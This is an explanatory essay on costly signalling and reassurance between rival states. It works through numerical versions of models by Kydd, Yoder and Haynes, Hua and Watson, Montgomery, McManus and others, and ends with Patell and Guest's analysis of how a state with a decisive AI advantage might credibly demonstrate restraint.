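A greedy type loses α/3 by cooperating, whatever the other side does. Against a cooperator it gets 2α/3 instead of α, and against a defector it gets 0 instead of α/3. Its prize is the chance to exploit a trusting security-seeker in the second round, which is worth 2/3 and comes with probability *t*. Copying stops paying once α/3 is at least 2*t*/3, or

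α ≥ 2*t*.

A security-seeker also loses α/3 by cooperating with a defector, but it gains α/3 by cooperating with a cooperator. Its average loss in the first round is therefore α(1 − *t*)/3 − α*t*/3, which equals α(1 − 2*t*)/3. Its prize is mutual cooperation in the second round instead of mutual defection. That is also worth 2/3 with probability *t*. So it cooperates as long as α(1 − 2*t*) is no more than 2*t*, or

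α ≤ 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

Once trust reaches one half, the security-seeker's average loss is zero or negative, and the upper limit disappears.

These two conditions match the predictions that Yoder and Haynes list for 18 combinations of trust and stakes. With trust of one third, they predict partial copying at α of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, separation at 0.8 and 1, and mutual defection at 2. An α of 2 lies exactly on the upper edge, where a security-seeker is indifferent, and they count it as defection. With trust of one half, an α of 1 lies exactly on the lower edge, and they count it as separation.

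### A small step that must be the right size

The formulas support Kydd's conclusion that security-seekers can reassure each other no matter how low their trust is, because 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*) exceeds 2*t* whenever trust is between zero and one half. But the range between these two values becomes very narrow as trust falls.

| Trust | Greedy types stop copying at α = | Security-seekers give up above α = | Upper edge divided by lower edge | Security-seeker's gain from cooperating at the lower edge |
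|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.00 | no limit | no limit | 0.333 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 0.148 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0.053 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.013 |
| 0.05 | 0.100 | 0.111 | 1.11 | 0.003 |

When trust is one third, a wide range of first-round sizes works. A first round worth as much as the second would work even if trust were really 0.4. When trust is 0.05, the first round must be worth between 10 and 11.1 percent of the second. If the rivals overestimate trust by a single percentage point, they will look for a first round worth between 12 and 13.6 percent of the second, which is too large for a security-seeker to risk.

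The security-seeker has little reason to take even a correctly sized step. At trust of 0.05, cooperating raises its expected payoff over both rounds by at most 0.003, or about 1 percent. Nineteen times out of twenty, the other side is greedy and exploits the security-seeker's cooperation. A leader would have to defend a policy that nearly always ends in a small humiliation, on the grounds that its rare successes slightly outweigh its failures.

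In this model there is always a middle range, as Kydd argues and the offensive realists deny. However, the realists could fairly reply that no government can measure trust or stakes to within a percentage point. In the laboratory test, cooperation did become harder to establish when initial trust was lower.

### Why the window stays open

In the terms of the one-sender model, the prize of being trusted is 2*t*/3 for both types, but the loss per unit of α is 1/3 for a greedy type and (1 − 2*t*)/3 for a security-seeker. This difference comes entirely from meetings with a cooperator, where only a greedy type gives up anything by cooperating. As trust falls, such meetings become rare and the two types' losses converge, but they remain unequal as long as there is any chance that the other side is a security-seeker.

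One can object to calling this a costly signal. In most signalling models, the sender accepts a loss mainly to change the receiver's beliefs, as Spence's workers do when they pay for schooling. In Kydd's model, first-round cooperation can bring an immediate reward if the other side also cooperates. α measures how much there is to gain or lose, and a security-seeker may end up losing nothing.

The objection describes the model accurately. If its trust is above one half, a security-seeker would cooperate in the first round even if there were no second. Below one half, it expects a loss from doing so, but it still comes out ahead if the other side is also a security-seeker.

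The possible reward in the first round keeps Kydd's window open. Suppose that round is replaced with a pure cost, so that each side can burn a sum of money before the second round, and a given sum hurts both types equally. A greedy type stops copying when the sum reaches 2*t*/3, and a security-seeker refuses to burn more than 2*t*/3, so the window shrinks to a single point at every level of trust. "Risky cooperation" would therefore be a better name for the gesture than "costly signal".

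The reward also depends on both sides moving simultaneously. If the other side doesn't cooperate in the first round, either type is certain to lose α/3 by cooperating, so the loss doesn't distinguish them. Kydd applied the model to Mikhail Gorbachev's dramatic and often unilateral steps to reassure the United States. A unilateral step can separate the types only if it hurts a greedy leader more for some other reason, such as the loss of forces needed for an attack.

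### What the result assumes

Both players know α and *t*, and *t* is the same for both. Yoder and Haynes report that unequal trust does not change Kydd's substantive conclusions, but with the payoffs above, it makes it harder to choose one first step that suits both sides. If A's trust in B is 0.1, A will risk no more than 0.25. If B's trust in A is above 0.125, a greedy B would copy any step that small. In that case, the two governments would need steps of different sizes to separate the types on both sides at once.

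The players must also be able to make the first step as small as they need. When the stakes are fixed, no security-seeker will take the first step if trust is below a certain level. Money is easy to divide, and a long border can be demilitarised one section at a time, but a state cannot open a tenth of a secret laboratory. *Starting Small* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2016) describes an experiment in which players could divide the stakes of a prisoner's dilemma between two rounds.

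In Kydd's model, types do not change between rounds, but this assumption can be relaxed a good deal. If a peaceful government has a one in ten chance of being replaced by a greedy one before the second round, a perfectly convincing first step raises trust to 0.9 instead of 1, which is still far above the threshold, although the prize is somewhat smaller.

A bigger difficulty is that exploitation in the first round does not weaken the victim in the second. Suppose instead that any first step, however small, exposes a security-seeker to lasting damage worth 0.05, perhaps because inspectors learn where it keeps its weapons. With trust of 0.05, the expected damage is 0.0475 and the prize is only 0.033. Reducing α does not help, because the damage does not shrink with the stakes. The window now closes when trust falls below about 0.07. The two-round model also has no power shift. Yoder and Haynes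 cite later models that include one and in which reassurance is still possible, though shifting power creates further obstacles.

### Restraint that comes in one size

Kydd had studied a less flexible gesture in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997). In that model, each state decides whether to build weapons and whether to attack, and it reassures its rival by not building. Each state is unsure of its rival's fears as well as its aims. Before play starts, each privately receives a report about its rival that may be wrong. A security-seeker is trusting if its report is reassuring and fearful if it is alarming, but its rival does not know which report it received.

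In one equilibrium, trusting security-seekers refrain from building while fearful ones build alongside the greedy. A build-up should then alarm even an observer with no psychological bias. Suppose half of all states are greedy and half of the security-seekers are fearful. Of every four states, two are greedy and build, one is fearful and builds, and one holds back. The probability that a state is a security-seeker therefore falls from one half to one third if it builds and rises to 1 if it holds back. Two security-seekers can thus drive each other into an arms race through reasonable inferences, though earlier writers often blamed such spirals on misperception.

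Kydd then asks when even a fearful security-seeker will refrain from building. Weak states are especially likely to refrain, as are states that arms races and wars would hurt badly. Reassurance therefore depends on circumstances that a government cannot easily change. Such a state's restraint is also convincing only if a greedy state in the same position would have built.

The article already contains the idea behind the 2005 book's model, that a persuasive signal needs "some middling value of risk". The book reaches a much more optimistic conclusion because its model lets the players adjust that risk. *Overcoming Mistrust* (Kydd 2000) also finds that small cooperative gestures can build trust in groups of more than two.

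### More than two rounds

In the two-round model, a greedy type that copies the first step can exploit its victim at full stakes in the second round. A longer relationship changes both the gain from betrayal and the best time to betray.

Suppose that ten full-stakes rounds follow the first step. Two security-seekers can cooperate in all ten. A greedy impostor can cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, but it can exploit its partner only once before losing the partner's trust. Against a security-seeker, the prize of being trusted is now 20/3 for a security-seeker and 11/3 for a greedy type, whereas with one later round it was 2/3 for both. With trust of 0.05, the separation window for the size of the first step runs from 0.55 to 1.11, so its upper edge is about twice its lower edge. The first step is still small compared with everything that follows. A long future therefore makes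 it much easier to choose a first step that separates the two types, provided that the security-seekers expect the relationship to last.

In *Starting small and renegotiation*, the economist Joel Watson (1999) models relationships in which the stakes can rise gradually. Two partners set the stakes together, but each decides separately whether to cooperate or betray, unsure of the other's type. As in Kydd's model, good types can establish lasting cooperation as long as they start small, however unlikely they initially think it is that the other is good.

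Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, work out the timing in a version with one-sided uncertainty. In each period a manager sets the stakes, from 0 to 1, by choosing how much to entrust to a worker. If the worker cooperates, both earn an amount proportional to the stakes and the relationship continues, but if the worker betrays, it ends. Workers differ in *x*, their gain from betrayal at full stakes. If both sides discount the future at 10 percent per period, cooperating forever at full stakes is worth about 10, so a worker is good if *x* is below 10 and bad if it is above. Unlike a security-seeker in Kydd's model, a good worker may still be tempted to betray in a single round, but values the continuing relationship more.

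A bad worker will eventually betray, and the manager wants that to happen while the stakes are low. If the stakes rise too quickly, the worker will wait. A worker who delays keeps earning from cooperation and may betray at higher stakes, but gets the gain from betrayal later. These effects balance when the stakes grow at a rate of 0.1 − 1/*x* per period, which is about 6.7 percent for a worker with an *x* of 30 and 2 percent for one with an *x* of 12.5. In Hua and Watson's solution, the most tempted workers betray first. The stakes then have to rise more slowly, because the remaining bad workers are less tempted and more willing to wait.

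In the worked example, the bad workers' values of *x* are spread evenly from just above 10 to 30, and the manager loses as much from a betrayal at full stakes as one period of full cooperation would earn.

| Share of good workers | Starting stakes | Periods until full stakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.30 | 83 |
| 1/5 | 0.17 | 149 |
| 1/20 | 0.04 | 514 |

Trust can grow from a very low level, but it may take far longer than a government lasts. Much of the delay comes from workers who are barely bad and can wait. If the least tempted bad worker had an *x* of 12, a manager who starts with one good worker in three would reach full stakes in about 31 periods. Hua and Watson write that raising the top of the range also slows the process, but their formula implies the opposite. Raising it from 30 to 60 cuts the time to full stakes from 83 periods to about 45 and leaves the starting stakes unchanged.

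The process could be faster if the manager could make a binding promise to raise the stakes slowly. Hua and Watson describe an equilibrium in which every bad worker betrays in the first period, at low stakes, because the stakes are scheduled to take 30 periods to reach their maximum. But once a worker cooperates in the first period, the manager knows the worker is good and would rather go straight to full stakes. A bad worker who foresees this will cooperate once and then betray at full stakes. The quick test therefore works only if the manager keeps to the slow schedule even after learning that the worker is good. Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* finds that when two partners are uncertain about each other, types also separate quickly in the best equilibria, but not in the one that survives when the partners can renegotiate.

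States find it hard to make such promises. After a successful first step, a government that wants results has good reason to move to a larger agreement. Kydd's two-round model assumes this jump, so the first step cannot be smaller than 2*t*.

Hua and Watson's result, like Kydd's, depends on a range of possible stakes. If the manager had to entrust the worker with either everything or nothing, and good workers were rare enough, the relationship would never begin.

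## When the sacrifice costs the security-seeker too much

A state that fears attack can gain a lot by calming its rival, but it also has the most use for the troops it would have to send home. In the one-sender example, each disbanded division was a loss of 1 to a security-seeker and 3 to a greedy type, and a cut of between 2 and 3 divisions could separate them. If a third country now threatens the sender, each missing division might be a further loss of 1 to either type. The security-seeker then loses 2 per division and will disband at most 1.5. The greedy type loses 4 per division and stops copying at 1.5. Only a cut of exactly 1.5 divisions can still separate them, and if the threat is any greater, no cut can.

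Danger does not always have this effect, because a threatened state may also value trust more, since it can move troops from the calmed border to the other one. If that adds 1 to both types' prizes, the window reopens between 1.75 and 2 divisions. Smaller armies also cost less, and in the original example a saving of 0.5 per division for either type would widen the window to between 2.4 and 6. Reassurance is therefore hardest where each concession greatly increases a state's danger and a calmer rival does little to reduce it.

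### Offence, defence and the neutral balance

A state could avoid this problem if it could give up its means of attack without weakening its defences. Whether it can do so depends partly on the offence-defence balance, the relative ease of attacking and defending. One common measure of this balance, described in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden, 2021), is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of spending on defence. Theorists have generally thought that mobile forces favour the attacker and firepower favours the defender.

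Montgomery argues that safe reassurance requires offensive and defensive forces to be distinguishable and the balance between them to be neutral. A numerical example shows why. Suppose a state has four units of offensive forces and can convert them into defensive ones in full view of its rival. Trust is again worth 3 to a security-seeker and 6 to a greedy type. Each offensive unit is worth 2 to the greedy type as a means of conquest and nothing to the security-seeker. Conversion also changes how well the state can protect itself, which matters equally to both types.

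| Balance | Change in protection per unit converted | Most a security-seeker will convert | Greedy type stops copying at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offence strongly favoured | −3 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Offence slightly favoured | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Neutral | 0 | all 4 | 3 |
| Defence slightly favoured | +1 | all 4 | 6 (more than it has) |
| Defence strongly favoured | +3 | all 4 | never |

When offence has a strong advantage, even a state that only wants to be safe relies on offensive weapons. It will convert only one unit, and the greedy type will copy that. When the advantage is slight, converting two units distinguishes the types. Trust is worth 3 to the security-seeker, but it sacrifices 2 to earn that trust and is easier to attack afterwards.

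With a neutral balance, the security-seeker can convert three units and be as well protected as before. The greedy type would lose 6 in opportunities for conquest, as much as it would gain from being trusted, so it doesn't copy.

With a defensive advantage, converting makes the security-seeker safer, but it does the same for the greedy type. If the advantage is slight, a greedy type that converts everything loses 4 but gains 6 from being trusted, so it still copies. To stand out, the security-seeker must also disband some of its defensive forces. If each of these units is worth 2 to either type, disbanding one is enough to stop the copying, but this again takes 2 of the security-seeker's 3. If the advantage is strong, the greedy type converts for its own protection, and only a further loss of 6 would stop it from copying. The security-seeker will disband at most 1.5 defensive units, but it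 would have to disband three, which is the large concession that, in Montgomery's account, a defensive advantage forces on a peaceful state.

A rival that cannot tell the two kinds of forces apart learns nothing from a conversion and can judge only the size of the army. Suppose each general-purpose unit provides 2 of protection to either type, plus 2 of conquest to the greedy type. The greedy type stops copying cuts at 1.5 units, which is also the most the security-seeker will accept. The separation window is therefore a single point, and a cut of that size uses up the security-seeker's whole prize.

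Montgomery's claim is about revealing motives safely, so states may still be able to reveal them at some risk. The neutral condition also doesn't have to hold exactly. In the example, a security-seeker can still separate itself at no loss when the defensive advantage is up to 0.5 per unit. At an advantage of 1, it could still do so if each offensive unit were worth 3 to the greedy type instead of 2. A defensive advantage therefore mainly hides states with moderate ambitions, which can do without much offensive power. Yoder similarly concludes that when defence is cheaper, only the most extreme states would refuse to rely on it.

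Shiping Tang, a scholar of the security dilemma, debated the argument with Montgomery in *International Security* in 2007. Tang later wrote that "piecemeal cooperation builds trust, and more trust leads to more extensive cooperation", a line quoted in a Toda Peace Institute paper on the Taiwan Strait. If that is right, no single concession has to be both safe and decisive. A state can convert one unit, wait for its rival to respond, then convert another. But greedy states can copy the early steps too, as long as the trust they eventually gain is worth the total sacrifice. Small steps can still raise trust if some greedy states don't copy them, though a strong defensive advantage would give even those states a reason to do so.

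Offensive realists doubt that there is any distinction between offensive and defensive weapons because, as Blagden reports their case, governments can use forces built for defence to attack. Blagden agrees that the offence-defence balance is no reliable guide to a state's aims, but thinks it matters because it affects whether a state with a motive for aggression decides to fight. Rosato goes further and prefers to explain the security dilemma without offence-defence theory. Repurposing is a serious objection to the example above. If a greedy state could turn its defensive units back into offensive ones in a month, it would give up little by converting them to defence, and would copy the reassuring gesture even under a neutral balance.

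### Why promises bind better in threats

A promise with a heavy penalty for breaking it would also let a security-seeker reassure others without weakening itself. Political scientists call this tying hands and distinguish it from sinking costs, where the sender takes a loss immediately, whatever it does later. In the one-sender example, a penalty of 6 for attacking would deter a greedy type from making the promise.

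Yoder argues that leaders who make threats can often make such promises, while leaders who want to reassure usually cannot. A president who publicly vows to defend a disputed province and then backs down will look weak or incompetent, and voters may punish that. A president who really would fight loses nothing by making the vow, so resolved leaders can make the strongest vow available. The political scientist James Fearon concluded that a half-hearted vow suggests weakness.

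The money spent on moving troops to a disputed province as a threat is a sunk cost, but the deployment improves the sender's chances if war comes. A leader who is bluffing pays for the deployment and never uses it. Sending troops home as a reassuring gesture worsens the sender's chances in a war, so an honest sender that has misjudged its rival will have fewer soldiers when it needs them.

Voters punish leaders less reliably for breaking a promise of restraint. They tend to value a reputation for toughness, so a leader who abandons a concession for a hard line may become more popular. Allies might punish the leader instead, because a government that breaks its word to one country may break it to another. But Yoder points out that this works only if the state has allies that matter to it, they can credibly leave, and they disapprove of the policy change. An ally that fears the same rival may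 welcome the change.

A promise can also bind a government in situations the promise was not meant for. Kydd suggested that leaders could commit themselves to peace by publicly supporting a pacifist ideology, so that voters would punish aggression. Yoder objects that this would also make it harder to respond to hostile third parties. Suppose breaking a pledge not to rearm carries a penalty of 6, and there is one chance in five that a third country will force even a peaceful government to break it. The security-seeker then expects to lose 1.2, which is less than the 3 it gains from being trusted. If the chance rises above one half, the expected loss exceeds 3, and the security-seeker won't make the pledge.

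A narrower pledge not to attack one named rival would leave the government free to deal with others, but someone would still have to enforce it, even after the leader who made it had left office. Threats usually concern a crisis that will be over in weeks, while reassurance often has to work for decades. Fearon thought leaders would find it difficult to tie hands that far ahead.

Yoder draws the evidence for this contrast from the mechanisms that scholars have proposed, and accepts that how often governments use each kind is an empirical question. The literature may have missed some binding promises that do reassure. The contrast is also one of degree, since audiences would punish a government for breaking some promises of restraint.

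### What each gesture takes from an honest sender

A government that cuts its forces unilaterally can limit the danger from its rival by cutting only what the rival could not exploit, but then the rival learns less about the government's aims. The government has little control over the danger from third parties.

A security-seeker can lose something by not expanding, even though by definition it doesn't want its neighbour's land for its own sake. The land can contain a mountain pass, a port or a source of oil that would make the state safer. Yoder notes that when power depends on what a state holds, passing up an easy gain leaves even a peaceful state weaker than it could have been. A greedy state that holds back gives up the same security, along with the land it wanted.

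An arms control agreement that cuts both sides' arms equally may leave the balance between them unchanged, so a greedy state could sign it without harming its chances of conquest. To be convincing, the agreement has to favour the receiver, which leaves the sender more vulnerable. Verification adds to the danger because inspectors who can confirm that a state has kept its promise may also learn where it is weak. Similarly, a greedy state may accept trade on which both sides depend equally for the wealth it brings. The sender's good faith is easier to believe if it depends on the trade more than the receiver does, but the receiver can then threaten to cut it off.

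Choosing defensive weapons over offensive ones can cost an honest sender nothing, as in the conversion example, but it does have a cost when offensive weapons are more efficient. Buying defensive weapons is then better evidence of peaceful aims, but the buyer gets less protection for its money. Kydd and Glaser both acknowledge this problem.

States can also support a rival's preferred international order. Joining an institution proves little, because a state that wants to change the rules may join to gain influence over them. Building institutions and paying for them is more convincing, but even a state that likes the order has a reason to let others pay. Suppose an open trading system is worth 10 to a rising state, and its share of the upkeep would be 4. If the leading power will maintain the system anyway, the rising state gets 10 if it contributes nothing and 6 if it pays its share. It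 will contribute only if the trust it earns is worth at least 4.

Once the leading power can no longer maintain the system alone, the rising state would start to contribute, because holding back would mean losing 10 to save 4. Until then, a friendly free-rider behaves just like a hostile state waiting for a chance to overturn the order. In Yoder's example, Britain in the late nineteenth century could not easily tell whether a protectionist United States shared its preference for open trade. The peaceful state could safely send the signal but prefers not to make the sacrifice, so fear does not explain the failure.

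### Reform at home

In *The Domestic Sources of International Trust* (2026), Roseanne McManus and her coauthors look for a safer gesture outside foreign policy. Their main idea, according to Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*, is that a state's domestic policies can reveal its intentions without exposing it to exploitation by its rival.

Their model begins with a two-round game like Kydd's, in which both rounds matter equally. Mutual cooperation is worth 1 in each round and mutual defection is worth 0. In the article's main example, a state that cooperates with a defector gets −0.9. Exploiting a cooperator is worth 1.5 to a greedy type and −0.1 to a security-seeker, which prefers mutual defection to exploiting a partner.

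Suppose security-seekers cooperate in the first round, greedy types defect, and two security-seekers cooperate again in the second. With trust of *t*, a security-seeker expects 2*t* − 0.9(1 − *t*) from cooperating in the first round and −0.1*t* from defecting. Cooperating is better only if *t* is at least 0.30. If either side's trust is well below this level, that side defects in the first round whatever its type. The other side expects this and defects too, so neither learns anything and both defect again in the second round.

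Kydd's model avoids such a minimum level of trust only because the stakes of its first round can shrink. If the first round has to matter as much as the second, its security-seekers also refuse to cooperate when trust is below one quarter.

Shrinking the first step would not remove the minimum level of trust from the newer model, though. In that model, greedy types gain 1.5 from being trusted and security-seekers gain 1, whereas both types gained the same amount in the version of Kydd's game that Yoder and Haynes tested. As the first step gets smaller, greedy types become willing to copy it before mistrustful security-seekers become willing to take it. With the payoffs above, no size of first step can fully separate the types when trust is below about 0.17.

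McManus and her coauthors change a different feature of the first step, its independence. A choice is fully independent if the state making it gets the same payoff whatever a rival does. Reforming social welfare or land use comes close. Press freedom is less independent because a foreign government could use a free press to meddle in the state's politics, and an arms cut is highly dependent. Domestic policies tend to be more independent than foreign ones, though there are exceptions.

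In the model, independence runs from 0 to 1. At 0, a security-seeker that cooperates with a defector gets a payoff of −0.9. At 1, it gets a payoff of 1, the same as if the rival had cooperated, because it wanted the reform anyway. As independence rises, the security-seeker needs less trust to take the first step.

| Independence of the first step | Security-seeker's gain from taking it if the rival defects | Lowest trust at which it will do so |
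|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.9 | 0.30 |
| 0.15 | −0.6 | 0.22 |
| 0.30 | −0.3 | 0.125 |
| 0.45 | 0 | no minimum |
| 0.60 | 0.3 | no minimum |

At 0.45 or above, a security-seeker would carry out the reform even if it were certain that its rival was greedy. If both sides have choices this independent, they can begin to build trust from almost none. The formula for this threshold is *k*/(1 + *k* − *L*), where *k* is the loss from being exploited and *L* is a security-seeker's payoff from exploiting its partner. Under this formula, the threshold rises as either *k* or *L* increases, although McManus and her coauthors write that it falls. Doubling *k* to 1.8, for example, raises the threshold from 0.45 to 0.62.

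Above the threshold, the first step also has no upper limit on its size. A security-seeker that wants a reform for its own sake has no reason to prefer a small one, so the two sides don't need to find the narrow range that Kydd's model requires when trust is low. McManus and her coauthors see Gorbachev's domestic reforms, which were sweeping by Soviet standards, as such a step. A neutral balance between offence and defence helps in much the same way, because it lets a security-seeker convert its forces without losing protection, even if the rival turns out to be greedy.

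Independence also makes unilateral gestures informative, which they are not in Kydd's model. A security-seeker benefits from an independent reform as a first step even when its rival is sure to defect, but a greedy type doesn't. McManus and her coauthors find an equilibrium in which one state reforms in the first round while the other withholds cooperation, and both cooperate in the second round if they are security-seekers.

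The reforming state learns nothing about its partner from the first round, so it must already trust its partner a fair amount. With the payoffs above, its trust must be at least 0.45 for it to cooperate in the second round. But if its trust is too high, a greedy state in its position would also reform, to exploit the partner later. This lopsided arrangement seems more plausible between a patron and a client than between equal rivals, since a client often has more reason to trust its patron than the patron has to trust the client.

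### When a reform is cheap to copy

A domestic reform is evidence about a government's foreign policy only if governments that want the reform are more likely to be peaceful abroad. McManus and her coauthors argue that the reform need not be liberal, as long as governments that favor it tend to have aims compatible with the observer's. Their examples include a crackdown on communists that reassured the United States. Their argument requires only a moderate correlation between preferences at home and abroad.

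Suppose trust is 0.2, and 80 percent of security-seeking governments and 40 percent of greedy ones favour a reform. If every government does as it prefers, carrying out the reform raises trust to one third. That is below the 0.45 needed for cooperation in the second round, but above the 0.30 needed to begin with a foreign policy gesture. The reform can therefore prepare the way for arms control without proving that the reformer is peaceful. If a security-seeking government dislikes the reform and doesn't carry it out, trust in it falls to 0.08.

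Greedy governments that dislike the reform may carry it out anyway. If a greedy type gains 6 from being trusted and loses 0.5 per unit of reform, it will copy any reform smaller than 12 units. A security-seeker that wants the reform can reform as much as it likes, so the separation window has no upper limit. The lower limit is still 12 units, and releasing a few prisoners may fall well short of that.

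Economic reforms are a doubtful signal of peaceful intent because a greedy government may want a more productive economy to pay for a larger army. It loses nothing by liberalising trade or allowing private firms, so no amount of such reform would distinguish it from a peaceful one. A greedy government can also easily copy reforms that are easy to reverse. A ruler can relax censorship while a treaty is under negotiation and restore it after the rival has disarmed, but will find it much harder to take back powers from courts and elected councils that have started to use them.

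Foreign governments can make the problem worse by announcing which reforms they are looking for. In 2024, after rebels overthrew the Syrian government, President Biden's remarks suggested that American cooperation would depend partly on how the new rulers treated religious minorities. If a government protects minorities before anyone asks, it probably wants to protect them. But a greedy government also has a reason to protect them once it knows that aid and recognition depend on doing so.

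## When the greedy gain more from being trusted

In the one-sender example, trust was worth 6 to the greedy type and 3 to the security-seeker, because the greedy type could also use it to exploit its rival later. The gap can be much wider when the sender's power is growing.

### Waiting for strength

Suppose a rising greedy state could seize a province from its rival this year. The rival would respond with sanctions and a military build-up that ended the state's rise, so the seizure would be worth only 2 on balance. If the state instead behaves well for ten years and its rival does nothing to hold it back, it will be strong enough to take the province and much more, for a gain of 10. A government that discounts the future by 5 percent a year values that gain at about 6 today. Waiting is therefore worth about 4 more than acting now, and the government would accept any sacrifice smaller than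 that to keep its rival calm.

If the greedy type's power were growing faster and its later gain were 20, it would accept sacrifices of up to about 10. A security-seeker gets nothing extra from faster growth because it doesn't want the province. If trust is still worth 3 to the security-seeker, a gesture can separate the two only if each unit of sacrifice hurts the greedy type more than three times as much as it hurts the security-seeker.

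Yoder points out that during a power shift, the rising state's intentions matter most, because the declining state becomes more vulnerable to it every year. The declining state has usually already shown what it wants, when it was strongest. It also needs to learn the rising state's aims early, while it can still respond. But good behaviour is poor evidence of those aims while the rising state is still weak.

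Growing power has the opposite effect on threats. A rising state that is willing to fight now will be more willing later, and one that is bluffing would do better to back down and wait. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro similarly argue that greater power makes a state's threats more believable and its assurances less so. They conclude that powerful states need to build a reputation for restraint.

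### Patience and the greediest states

Waiting is better only if the government is patient. At a discount of 20 percent a year, a gain of 10 in ten years is worth about 1 today, which is less than the 2 from seizing the province now. The break-even rate is about 15 percent. A leader who expects to lose office, or who needs a success before the next election, may well discount the future that heavily.

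Haynes (2019), in *A Question of Costliness*, gives the example of Germany under Wilhelm II. By 1890 Wilhelm wanted colonies and a fleet that could challenge Britain's, but until 1897 Germany hid these aims to stay on good terms with London. It then pursued them openly, even during the Boer War, when a patient expansionist would have kept waiting because the war was speeding Britain's relative decline. Haynes argues that this was partly due to the rise of the Social Democrats at home, which left Wilhelm needing quick successes to satisfy his own supporters.

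A receiver often can't tell how patient the sender is, so it can't tell how big a sacrifice a concession is. Haynes models a receiver that is unsure of both the sender's aims and its time horizon. Under some conditions, short horizons make signals more credible, because greedy states are less willing to make sacrifices now to appear benign. Under others, short horizons encourage hedging, which makes it harder for a benign state to signal its intentions.

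Haynes also finds that the second kind of uncertainty can make cooperation possible in more cases. To illustrate one way this could happen, suppose again that B's trust is one third and its threshold is one half. If B knows that A is patient, greedy governments copy the gesture half the time, and B responds to it only some of the time. If B knows only that four in ten greedy governments are patient enough to copy, the gesture raises its trust to 0.56 even if all of those governments copy it. B can then always respond, so a patient, peaceful government benefits from B not knowing that it is patient.

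Impatience also helps explain why, in the models that Yoder reviews, the greediest states pursue their aims at once while moderately greedy ones copy reassuring gestures. Suppose a state can take half of what it wants now and lose 4 units to the opposition this provokes, or take 80 percent later without opposition. If it values later gains at half their size, waiting is as good as getting 40 percent now.

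| Value of everything the state wants | Payoff from acting now | Payoff from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 4 |
| 30 | 11 | 12 |
| 40 | 16 | 16 |
| 50 | 21 | 20 |

The 4 lost to opposition outweighs the benefit of getting more today for a moderately greedy state, but not for a very greedy one. But if the states in this example valued later gains at 70 percent of their size, waiting would be as good as getting 56 percent today, and no state would act now, however greedy. A receiver can therefore count on the greediest states to reveal themselves only if they have a lot to take immediately and are in a hurry.

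### A decisive advantage from AI

A state that expected to become unbeatable would have the most to gain by waiting. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest consider whether powerful AI, meaning systems that outperform humans at most or all cognitive tasks, might put the United States in this position. Some writers believe that a country with sole possession of such systems could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which would let it get its way in every sphere indefinitely. Patell and Guest say it is far from clear that this is possible, since the country would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a tolerable level. But rivals might fear it enough to attack first, so the United States would want to convince them that it would not "trample" them, Patell and Guest's term for using the advantage to threaten their survival.

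In the model, state A knows whether it is a security-seeker or a greedy type, and chooses a signal of size *m*. State B sees the signal and decides whether to launch a preventive war, in which each side loses *c*. If B holds off, A gains its decisive advantage and chooses whether to trample B. Trampling is worth *V* to a greedy type and nothing to a security-seeker, and B loses more from it than from a war.

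The result depends on the kind of cost the signal involves. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) classifies costs by when the sender incurs them and whether they depend on what it does later. Sunk costs and tied hands are two of the four combinations. An installment cost comes later, whatever the sender does. If the United States builds a nuclear base in an ally's territory, for example, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost. The sender incurs a reducible cost at once but can offset it later by keeping its word. In Quek's example, a state builds bomb shelters to show that it is ready to fight, and the shelters reduce its losses if it does. Patell and Guest instead let A recover the cost by keeping the peace.

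The payoffs to a greedy A are as follows. A security-seeker's are the same, except that *V* is 0.

| Kind of cost | B attacks first | A tramples B | A refrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | −*c* − *m* | *V* − *m* | −*m* |
| Installment | −*c* | *V* − *m* | −*m* |
| Tied hands | −*c* | *V* − *m* | 0 |
| Reducible | −*c* − *m* | *V* − *m* | 0 |

Suppose a war would lose each side 4, trampling B is worth 20 to a greedy A, and B will attack unless A sends the signal. With sunk costs, a security-seeker will sacrifice up to 4, the loss it avoids by preventing the war. A greedy A avoids the same loss and can also trample B afterwards, so it will sacrifice up to 24. A sacrifice large enough to deter the greedy type is therefore far larger than a security-seeker would make. Installment costs give the same result, because A bears them whether or not it tramples B. Partial copying doesn't make either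 signal work, since the greedy type has more to gain at any given chance of being believed.

Tied hands can prevent the war without revealing A's type. If A would incur a penalty of at least 20 for trampling B, even a greedy A has no reason to do it. Both types will accept the penalty clause, because peace is worth 0 to them and war is worth −4. The greedy type copies the peaceful type completely, so B learns nothing about A's aims, but B is safe anyway. A deposit of 20 that A loses if it tramples B works the same way.

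To separate greedy from peaceful types, Patell and Guest have to add a loss that only a greedy type suffers if it leaves its advantage unused, perhaps because it is more afraid that B will catch up. If this loss is at least 4 and the penalty is at least 24, a greedy A would rather fight at once than accept the penalty clause, and its refusal reveals its type. Even with this added loss, sunk and installment costs cannot separate the types.

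A deposit is riskier than a penalty for an honest sender, because in the model A also loses it if B attacks anyway. Suppose A makes a deposit of 20 to reduce the chance of attack. If B then attacks, A loses 24 in total. If the chance of attack is still more than one in six, the security-seeker does better to keep its money and accept that war is certain.

In practice, it is hard to make the penalty or deposit larger than the gain from trampling. Voters are no more reliable here than with other promises of restraint, and a state that had outgrown the international system might not care what other governments thought. Patell and Guest think concern for its reputation would still restrain the United States somewhat, since it might prefer merely outgrowing its rivals to ruling as a tyrant, but they think this concern would probably not be enough on its own.

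### What the argument depends on

Patell and Guest argue that sunk costs fail because a state with a decisive advantage could use that advantage at almost no risk. Their result also holds under a weaker assumption. If retaliation took 15 from A, trampling B would still be worth 5, and a greedy A would sacrifice up to 9, while a security-seeker would sacrifice up to 4. The two would be willing to sacrifice the same amount only if retaliation cancelled the whole gain, and then B would have nothing to fear. Retaliation matters more for tied hands and deposits, because a penalty of 5 would then be enough to cancel the remaining gain.

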